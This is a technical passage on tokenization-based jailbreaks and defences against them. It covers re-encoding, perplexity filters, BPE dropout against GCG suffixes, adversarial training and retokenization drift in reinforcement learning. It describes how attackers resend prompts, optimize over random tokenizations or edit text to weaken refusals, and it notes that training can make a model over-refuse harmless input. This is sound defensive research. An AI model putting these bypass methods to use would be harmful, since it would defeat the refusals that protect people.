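As a stricter approach, the service could record the token IDs the model generates and accept a non-canonical stretch only if it exactly matches an earlier answer. This needs storage, and it doesn't help with answers that came from another server.

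A service can reject tokens for the 13 bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8 without risking false alarms, because text can't produce them. It can't safely reject other byte tokens, because legitimate text does produce them. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* estimates that the 115 valid non-ASCII byte tokens make up about 0.2 percent of the tokens Qwen3.8 processes, mostly from emoji, rare Chinese characters and scripts that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

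Another option is to flag input with high perplexity, meaning that the model assigns its tokens a low probability on average. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. The filter caught virtually every prompt with a GCG suffix, but it also flagged an average of 6 percent of ordinary instructions, or 9 percent when it checked ten tokens at a time. It would probably catch many non-canonical sequences, since they are improbable too, but the round-trip comparison is more precise at detecting them and doesn't require running the model.

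### Random re-tokenization

Optimized suffixes depend on particular combinations of tokens, so splitting those tokens may stop them from working. Jain and colleagues tested this idea with BPE dropout, which skips each merge with a fixed probability. A typed prompt goes in, and a random tokenization with more tokens than usual comes out. They attacked three models with a 20-token GCG suffix, optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, and averaged four runs because the tokenization varies. The table gives attack success rates with normal encoding and with 40 percent of merges skipped, the best setting for Vicuna and Guanaco:

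| Model | Suffix, normal | Suffix, dropout | No suffix, normal | No suffix, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defence clearly weakened the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco. Falcon complied with most harmful requests even without a suffix, so the defence had few refusals to restore. Asking another model to paraphrase the prompt worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate to 5 percent on Vicuna and 33 percent on Guanaco, close to the rates without a suffix.

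The defence also made the models' answers to ordinary prompts worse. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4 to 47.6 percent and Guanaco's from 53.2 to 48.9 percent. The extra tokens also take up more of the space available for the prompt.

Later tests found larger reductions in attack success. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied a retokenization defence to models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Across ten of them, GCG's average success rate fell from about 51 to 13 percent. With the defence, the rate ranged from 3 percent for the smallest Llama 3.2 to 31 percent for a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters. Some of the reduction may come from small models failing to understand the retokenized request, because a confused answer also counts as a failed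 attack.

### Attacks that anticipate the randomness

An attacker can adapt to the dropout defence. Jain and colleagues tried a suffix made of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves almost no merges to skip. Against the defence, it succeeded 11 percent of the time on Vicuna, 50 percent on Guanaco and 81 percent on Falcon, and it beat the ordinary suffix only on Falcon. However, they had optimized it without dropout. A stronger attack would test each candidate suffix in several random tokenizations and keep the one that works best on average. This would multiply the computation the search needs. Jain and colleagues consider that increase valuable in itself, because attacks on language models already require a lot of computation.

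Resending the same prompt takes much less work, and it can succeed because every attempt gets a new tokenization. If each attempt on Vicuna had an independent 52 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 89 percent of the time, more than the 79 percent without the defence. The real figure is probably lower, since some requests are likely to fail under nearly every tokenization.

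The service could generate answers to several random versions of the prompt and follow the majority. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes voting over altered prompts as effective but impractical, because the model has to process every copy. Voting helps only when most versions lead to a refusal. If the model has an 11 percent chance of complying with each version, a vote over five independent versions lowers the chance of compliance to about 1 percent. If the chance for each version is 52 percent, the vote raises it to 54 percent.

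### The effect on refusals

Random re-tokenization can weaken a model's refusals. Jain and colleagues noticed this two years before *Adversarial Tokenization* used the effect as an attack. In their experiments, re-tokenizing plain harmful requests with dropout raised compliance, and they concluded that models are worse at refusing when the usual tokenization is disrupted. They read the answers to confirm that these were coherent.

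The defence can increase the total number of harmful answers. On Vicuna, it lowers the success rate by 27 percentage points for requests with a GCG suffix but raises it by 5 points for plain requests. The total therefore rises if fewer than about 16 percent of harmful requests carry such a suffix. For Guanaco, the break-even point is about 4 percent. These estimates are rough because they rest on small differences between the rates for plain requests.

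A service could reduce this side effect by retokenizing only suspicious prompts, such as those that a perplexity filter flags. Jain and colleagues recommend combining detection with changes to the input, because a false alarm then leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. Developers could also fine-tune the model on random tokenizations, which makes it more robust to non-canonical input, according to *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026).

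Random re-tokenization is a poor defence against an attack that changes only the tokenization. It replaces the attacker's token sequence with another non-canonical one, which may also elicit compliance. Canonical re-encoding is a better choice because it restores the form in which the model learned to refuse.

### Open weights and edited text

Baser and colleagues point out that none of these measures can be enforced on someone who runs an open-weight model locally. Developers can ship a tokenizer that always re-encodes its input, but the user can remove that step or call the model without the tokenizer.

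Re-encoding also does not stop attacks that work as text. A GCG suffix that has passed a conversation filter is already canonical, so re-encoding leaves it unchanged. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) reports that small edits to a request's text can break its words into unusual tokens and make the model less likely to refuse. Those tokens are the canonical tokenization of the edited text, so re-encoding does not change them and a check for non-canonical input does not flag them.

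## Adversarial training when attacks are token sequences

Adversarial training changes the model's weights rather than its input. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it to refuse the prompts that succeed. If they find the attacks by searching over token IDs, the model may train on sequences that no user can submit. The training program may also alter an attack before the model trains on it.

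### The training objective

Let θ stand for the model's weights, x for a harmful request, and y for the response the developer wants, usually a refusal. A(x) is the set of inputs an attacker could use to make the request. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimize

the average over x of [the maximum over z in A(x) of L(θ, z, y)],

where L(θ, z, y) = −log P(y | z) is large when the model is unlikely to refuse input z. The maximum stands for the attacker, who picks the input that works best against the current weights. The minimum stands for the developer, who adjusts the weights. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a language model, so programs alternate between searching for a strong attack and updating the weights on it. They also train on harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model could otherwise minimize the loss by refusing everything.

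The result depends on what A(x) contains. There are three natural choices:

- **Encoded texts:** the token sequences that the deployed system produces from text a user can enter.
- **All ID sequences:** every sequence of vocabulary entries up to some length, reachable or not.
- **All embedding sequences:** every sequence of vectors of the kind that the model looks up for its tokens, including vectors that belong to no token.

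Every encoded text is a sequence of token IDs, and every sequence of token IDs corresponds to a sequence of embeddings. The worst-case loss over all ID sequences is therefore at least as high as the worst-case loss over encoded texts, and the worst-case loss over all embedding sequences is at least as high as the worst-case loss over ID sequences.

Suppose the toy tokenizer encodes the request "a", and an attacker can add one more token. The losses are invented:

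| Input | Can a user produce it? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | yes | 0.3 |
| a, ab | yes | 0.5 |
| a, b | no | 0.6 |
| a, c | yes | 0.8 |
| a, abc | yes | 1.2 |
| a, bc | no | 2.0 |

A user who types "ab" or "abc" sends the model a single token, with a loss of, say, 0.7 or 0.9. Training on encoded texts would therefore start with a|abc, the worst input that a user can produce. Training on all ID sequences would start with a|bc, which is unreachable. If an update lowers the loss on a|bc from 2.0 to 0.2, an exact search picks a|abc in the next round, so the unreachable sequence has added only one update. But a real vocabulary allows an enormous number of unreachable sequences, and training may end before the search has covered the reachable ones.

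The larger set may also teach the model a shortcut. If many harmful training examples contain non-canonical token pairs and the harmless ones contain none, the model can learn to refuse whenever such a pair appears. It would look robust in tests that score token IDs but remain vulnerable to typed attacks. It might also refuse harmless conversations in which a program sends back an earlier answer in a non-canonical tokenization. Developers could prevent this by including harmless requests with non-canonical tokenizations in the training set.

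The table compares what training on each set can achieve:

| Attack set | What the model learns | What is wasted | What is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded texts | To refuse harmful requests that users can type | Nothing on unreachable inputs | Attacks by people who can submit token IDs |
| All ID sequences | To refuse harmful requests however they are tokenized | Updates on unreachable inputs, if the service accepts only text | Reachable attacks that a limited search doesn't find |
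| Embedding sequences | To keep refusing when the input vectors change | Updates on vectors that match no token | Real prompts outside the region the training covers |

For a hosted model that accepts only messages, the right attacks to train on are token sequences that the tokenizer produces from text. Developers who release a model's weights have a reason to include other tokenizations. Covering more tokenizations may also have side effects, as when repeatedly editing one fact to cover them disturbed related facts.

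### Where a training loop can corrupt an attack

A program that trains on suffixes from a token search usually works in a loop:

1. It encodes a request with the chat template.
2. It searches for a suffix that makes the model comply.
3. It stores the attack as text or as token IDs.
4. It appends the desired refusal and builds a mask, which marks the positions that count toward the loss.
5. It updates the weights.
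6. It returns the attack to a pool, from which a later search can continue.

The tokens can first change when the attack is stored. If the search finds an unreachable sequence and the program stores it as text, the model trains on the re-encoded version, which may be a much weaker attack. The model may already refuse that version, in which case it learns little from the update, even though the search was logged as a success.

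A change in length also shifts every later position. Suppose the toy system receives the request "c" with the suffix a|bc, and the refusal consists of two tokens, r1 and r2. After the program saves the prompt as text and encodes it again, the suffix is the single token abc:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the search | c | a | bc | end of turn | r1 | r2 |
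| After re-encoding | c | abc | end of turn | r1 | r2 | end of answer |

If the program keeps the old mask, which marks positions 4 and 5, it trains the model on r2 and the end of the answer but not on r1. The first token of a response often determines whether the rest is a refusal, so this error removes the most useful part of the example. If the suffix becomes longer instead, the mask covers part of the template, and the model learns to write an end-of-turn marker that the system should supply. The same shift affects the next search, because GCG needs the starting position of its target.

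Changes that preserve the number of tokens are harder to notice. When h|aving becomes hav|ing, the mask still fits and no error appears, but the model trains on tokens the search never tested.

Attacks in a pool become outdated as the weights change, so programs keep improving them. If a program stores a suffix as token IDs and reuses it with other requests, each new request can create a new merge where it meets the suffix, as "a" does before the toy suffix bc. The bad join can then persist through many rounds.

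If attackers can submit only text, the program can avoid these errors by storing the user's message as text, encoding the complete conversation before each update, and computing the mask from the resulting tokens. It also needs a conversation filter during the search, because re-encoding may otherwise change the token sequence that worked. If attackers can submit token IDs, the program should instead keep the IDs from the search through the update without decoding them.

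### R2D2 and the cost of discrete attacks

Early attempts at adversarial training for language models did little to improve robustness, partly because generating attacks was slow. *SmoothLLM* estimates 90 minutes per GCG suffix. At that rate, generating 1,000 suffixes would take 1,500 hours on one processor, and the suffixes would go out of date as training changed the model. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, so the attacks didn't adapt to the model during fine-tuning.

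*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more efficient adversarial training method, R2D2, alongside its benchmark. R2D2 generates adversarial suffixes with GCG during training, and it seems to have been the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. Mazeika and colleagues report that it defended against GCG better than earlier methods. They also mention a method from the same period that generated new attacks four times during training, a compromise between using a fixed set of attacks and searching for new ones continuously.

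GCG searches over token IDs, but a training program can pass its output to the trainer as either IDs or strings. If an implementation of R2D2 passes IDs, the model trains on exactly what the search found, which may include sequences that no text produces. If it passes strings, the model trains only on sequences that text can produce, but some may differ from the attacks that the search selected. Anyone who adapts the method can check whether a suffix changes by comparing its IDs at the end of the search with those in the training batch.

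The robustness test needs the same check. If it passes token IDs directly to the model, a low attack success rate could mean that the model has become robust mainly to sequences that the tokenizer never produces from text.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Embedding-space training avoids the search over tokens. It starts with the embeddings e of a correctly encoded prompt and adds a small change δ to them. The program then repeats three steps:

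1. It runs the model on e + δ and computes how the loss responds to small changes in δ.
2. It moves δ slightly in the direction that makes a refusal less likely.
3. If δ has become longer than a fixed limit ε, it shrinks δ back to that length.

After a few repetitions, the trainer updates the weights so that the model refuses e + δ. Because vectors can change continuously, each step needs only a gradient, not an evaluation of hundreds of candidate tokens. By Geisler and colleagues' timings for Llama 3, 500 GCG steps take about 11 minutes, while ten gradient computations take about one second. The number of vectors stays the same, so masks and targets can't shift, and there are no token IDs to decode.

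However, the gap between these vectors and real text is large. Suppose the toy model's vectors for a and c are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If ε is 0.1, no allowed change turns one token into the other. Whenever ε is smaller than the shortest distance between any two token vectors, the original prompt is the only real token sequence in the set. The model therefore trains on many inputs that nobody can type, but never on the altered prompts an attacker would send.

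Such training can still help, because robustness to small changes in the vectors may carry over to larger changes in the tokens, though the objective doesn't guarantee this. Raising ε brings more tokens within reach, but the vectors may then stop representing the original request, in which case a refusal is no longer clearly the right response.

Perturbing embeddings also cannot change the number of tokens. Splitting abc into a|bc adds a position, so no change to the single vector for abc can reproduce the split, however large ε is. A program can imitate a suffix by adding free vectors after the prompt, but to imitate a new tokenization, it must start from one with the right number of tokens.

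Mixed methods such as MixAT reduce the gap by first changing the text, for instance with a paraphrase, and then perturbing the embeddings of the new prompt. The perturbations then start from different reachable prompts, which are spread more widely than the vectors around a single request. The perturbed vectors still match no text, so developers need to test any model trained this way with attacks that pass through the ordinary encoder.

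### Training on random tokenizations

Developers can also vary the tokenization of training examples at random, without searching for the worst one. This replaces the maximum in the objective with an average over tokenizations v drawn from a distribution Q:

the average over x of [the average over v from Q of L(θ, v, y)]

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* tests how well this protects a model against both random and adversarial tokenizations. The experiments use four ways of drawing tokenizations:

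- StochasTok picks a token at random, splits it into two vocabulary entries, and repeats this a set number of times.
- StochasTok-uni first decides how many times to split each canonical token and then picks uniformly among all tokenizations with that many splits.
- Uniform-k picks uniformly among tokenizations of the whole text at a given distance from the canonical one, so its tokens can cross canonical boundaries.
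- Uniform picks among all tokenizations of the text with equal probability.

StochasTok can't reach every tokenization. For example, if the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into re|vol|ution, because the first split would have to create one of the missing entries. StochasTok also produces some tokenizations more often than others.

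The main experiments use Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional weights, for 1,500 steps. The training set had 10,000 questions about the spelling of common English words, such as which of four words ends in a given letter, with ten random tokenizations of each. The test used 500 questions, each in its canonical form and in ten uniformly drawn tokenizations. The table gives the accuracy by training method and by the average number of splits per canonical token:

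| Training tokenization | Splits per token | Canonical test | Random test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok-uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Uniform-k | 0.1 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| StochasTok-uni | 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Uniform-k | 0.5 | 96.2% | 95.6% |

One split for every two tokens was enough to remove nearly all of the loss without hurting accuracy on canonical questions. With 500 questions, the standard error near 94 percent accuracy is about one percentage point, so the small differences in the canonical column mean little.

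The adversarial test adapts the greedy search of Geh and colleagues. It looks for the tokenization of a question that most favours a wrong answer over the correct one, and stops when no neighbouring tokenization is better. The canonically fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 94 to 6.1 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four words, because the attack steers the model toward wrong answers. The model trained with Uniform-k kept 69.6 percent accuracy.

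Training on random tokenizations protects well against random changes but only partly against a search for tokenizations with high loss, because the average loss can be low while a few tokenizations still have a high one. True adversarial training would include the tokenizations that the search finds, but it would take much more compute per example.

A further experiment suggests that the broader sampling methods did better mainly because they could produce more tokenizations, rather than because they sampled more evenly. All the random methods were about equally robust when the attack started from the canonical tokenization and considered only close neighbours. The methods that could produce more tokenizations did better when the attack started from a random tokenization or searched a larger neighbourhood. Drawing more evenly from the same set of tokenizations made no significant difference.

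### What random tokenization costs

The researchers also trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch on web text, with StochasTok at half a split per token. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on canonical text and fell from 474.7 to 30.3 on text with half a split per token. The increase means that the model gives the correct canonical token about 56 percent of its former probability, as a geometric average. Much of the lost probability presumably goes to other ways of splitting the same words, so the figure probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost.

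The loss is smaller in question answering. On an easy set of science questions, accuracy on canonically tokenized questions fell from 37.8 to 33.0 percent, while accuracy on randomly split questions rose from 27.2 to 31.2 percent. Part of the decline may come from the scoring, which compares the probabilities of canonically tokenized answers. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* suggests avoiding this in fine-tuning by varying the tokenization of the question and keeping the answer canonical. For safety training, that would mean splitting the request in many ways but always keeping the refusal canonical.

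Using random tokenization in both pretraining and fine-tuning worked better than using it in fine-tuning alone. On CUTE, a character-manipulation benchmark, the small model with canonical pretraining and Uniform-k fine-tuning scored 74 percent normally and 43 percent under attack. With random tokenization in pretraining as well, it scored 86 and 71 percent. This fits Geh and colleagues' suggestion that the variety of pretraining data matters, although the experiment measures spelling and not refusals.

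The trained model needs no extra computation to answer canonical prompts. Training takes more computation because splitting each token once doubles the length of the randomized text. Sampling tokenizations also adds computation. StochasTok-uni lists the tokenizations of each token separately, and their number grows exponentially with the token's length but stays manageable for short tokens. Uniform-k uses the diagram of tokenizations, and the computation needed to build it grows at most with the square of the text's length.

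BPE dropout is simpler but harder to control. For one sentence of about a hundred characters, skipping a quarter of the merges caused 3 splits on average, while skipping half caused 22. A developer who wants a certain number of splits has to tune the dropout rate for each tokenizer and kind of text.

Putting examples in the prompt can also help without any training. Given ten solved spelling questions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 70.3 percent of randomly tokenized test questions when the examples were tokenized canonically and 81.7 percent when they were tokenized uniformly at random. In a separate adversarial test with five examples, accuracy rose from 18.8 to 51.0 percent with StochasTok-uni. The gains under random tokenization were mostly much smaller on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

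*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* also derives an upper limit on how much a model's output can change under k token edits. The limit grows with √k and with the size of the model's weights. Its proof assumes that k edits change k positions and leave the rest unchanged. The proof as written doesn't cover splitting a token in two, which moves every later token by one position and so can change many more than k positions. The limit also doesn't show that random tokenization makes the relevant weights smaller. The paper's experiments are therefore better evidence that random tokenization improves robustness.

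However, the fine-tuned models answered the same kinds of spelling question in training and testing. When Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned on randomly tokenized English and tested many languages, the relative loss from random tokenization hardly changed. None of the experiments measured whether a model refuses retokenized harmful requests more often, so the gains on spelling questions may not carry over to refusals.

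### The same fault in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides measurements of what happens when a trainer re-encodes token sequences. In this kind of training, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and the trainer raises the probability of answers that scored above average. For a sampled sequence T with advantage A, which is positive for a good answer and negative for a bad one, the basic update follows the gradient of

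A × log P(T).

If the system stores the answer as text and encodes it again, the trainer uses P(encode(decode(T))) instead. Suppose the toy model receives a reward for generating a|bc. After re-encoding, the trainer raises the probability of the single token abc, which the model didn't generate. The text and the reward are correct, but the update credits the wrong tokens. Engineers call this retokenization drift.

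The usual remedy, known as token-in, token-out, is to pass token IDs in both directions. The model's server returns the IDs it sampled along with the text, and the trainer uses those IDs. To avoid drift, *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design throughout its system for training agents.

The remedy is harder to apply to agents because their software rebuilds the conversation as text before each step. In T1, Yang and colleagues combine the steps into one sequence and mask everything except the tokens the model generated. When a re-encoded answer has the same text as the original but different IDs, the program trains on the original IDs. In a check of 1,402 samples, no token that counted toward the loss had drifted.

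With these measures, the log-probabilities that the training and generating systems assigned to the same tokens differed by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.021 without them. But the comparison also included a second change, which made both systems use the same parts of the network for each token, so the improvement can't be credited to token handling alone.

Restoring the original token IDs can introduce another mismatch. He et al. point out that if the model read the re-encoded version before writing its next answer, a trainer that restores the original IDs evaluates that answer after a token sequence the model never saw. A check limited to tokens that count toward the loss would miss this, because the altered tokens are in the context.

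He and colleagues compare several ways to keep each answer with its actual prompt. Training on every step separately is correct but repeats the computation for long shared prompts. Tree-structured training processes a shared beginning once and then follows each branch, which requires special software. Their system, Agent Lightning, joins two steps only if the token IDs match exactly and otherwise starts a new training sample. In their runs with a coding agent, only 36 percent of attempts remained a single sample, and the average attempt produced 2.4 samples. Drift causes some of these breaks, while others come from summaries of the conversation or from subtasks given to other agents.

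### How far re-encoding moves an update

Dong and Qin measured the effect on a single update. They took one batch of answers, computed an update from the original tokens, and computed another after splitting some tokens in two. The text, rewards and starting weights were the same. They then compared the difference with the one caused by using an entirely different batch:

c = the distance between two updates / their average length

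R = average c after splitting tokens / average c after replacing the batch

An R of 1 means that changing the tokenization moves the update as far as replacing all of the data.

Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters was trained on three-digit addition in batches of eight answers. R was 0.475 with 3 percent of tokens split, 0.556 with about 4 percent split (one random token per answer), and 0.945 with about a third split. R also rose with the share of split tokens in three larger models.

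Splitting the earliest possible token in each answer gave an R of 0.715, compared with 0.433 for the latest. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter lowered the average R from 0.764 to 0.511 but didn't eliminate the effect. The effect also remained when the researchers compared gradients directly, so the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, wasn't the only cause.

The differences could still cancel out over many batches. Dong and Qin tested this with an alignment score ρ, which is 0 if the differences point in unrelated directions and 1 if they are identical. The score was 0.145 with a third of the tokens split and 0.160 with only the earliest token split, compared with 0.011 for differences between batches. For N differences of similar size, the shared direction contributes more than the separate parts once N exceeds 1 + 1/ρ, which is about seven batches at a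 score of 0.160. This assumes that the direction persists during training, but Dong and Qin measured it only at fixed checkpoints.

### Why reweighting doesn't repair the update

Dong and Qin prove that giving each token a different weight can't correct the mismatch in general. Their proof uses a simplified model that stores its probabilities in tables.

Suppose a model generates one of four strings, with probabilities of 0.25 for aa, 0.25 for ab, 0.4 for ba and 0.1 for bb. One tokenizer has a token for each string, and the other has a token for each letter. The model samples ab, and the trainer raises the probability of ab.

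With one token per string, one table holds all four probabilities. An update of size λ lowers the score of each unsampled string by λ times its probability. The scores of ba and bb fall by 0.4λ and 0.1λ, so with λ = 1 the ratio of their probabilities falls from 4 to about 2.96. With one token per letter, the ratio depends on a separate table for what follows b. The sampled string starts with a, so the update does not change that table, and the ratio stays at 4 whatever weights the trainer uses.

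So whenever ba and bb have different probabilities, the two tokenizations give the same result only if neither update changes anything. Real networks share weights between contexts, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But all five training objectives the researchers tried on real models left a large difference.

### The effect on accuracy

A large change in one update needn't make the final model worse. Dong and Qin ran 18 pairs of training runs on school mathematics problems. Both runs in a pair used the same fixed answers, but one had a tenth of the tokens split. The run with the original tokens ended with a higher score in 14 pairs, and its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval was −1.2 to 3.8 points, so the average effect could be zero.

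The researchers had planned to exclude pairs where the run with original tokens ended below 10 percent accuracy. Applying this rule removes two pairs and raises the average to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. They give more weight to the result for all pairs, because the rule drops cases where the original tokens did badly. Training was also noisy. When both runs used canonical tokens and differed only in the order of the data, the differences in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

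In the same paper's test of real answers, re-encoding changed at most 0.08 percent of tokens, a far smaller share than these experiments split. Of the 274 places where re-encoding changed tokens, 201 involved a merge, 65 moved a boundary and only 8 involved a split. The experiments show how sensitive an update is to tokenization, but not that ordinary drift does much harm.

### What carries over to adversarial training

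The measurements show that two examples with identical text can train a model differently. It is therefore not enough to check that an attack's text is unchanged after storage, and reweighting the tokens won't reliably correct a mismatch.

The size of the effect in reinforcement learning doesn't carry over to adversarial training. In reinforcement learning, the altered tokens are part of the answer and count toward the loss, whereas in adversarial training they are part of the prompt, and the loss usually covers only the refusal. A changed prompt affects the update indirectly, by changing the context in which the model learns to refuse.

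Other differences suggest that re-encoding could harm adversarial training more. Models rarely write non-canonical sequences, whereas *AdversariaLLM* found that more than half of GCG's candidates failed a round-trip filter. Re-encoding an answer also leaves its reward valid, since the reward depends on the text. But a search selects an attack for the model's response to particular token IDs, so re-encoding the attack can remove the property that made it worth training on.

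The remedy also depends on the purpose. Reinforcement learning should keep the sampled IDs because those are the tokens the model generated. Adversarial training for a text-only service should use the IDs that the deployed encoder produces from the whole conversation, even if the search found different ones. Using token-in, token-out for this training without a conversation filter would preserve unreachable attacks and train the model on inputs it will never receive.
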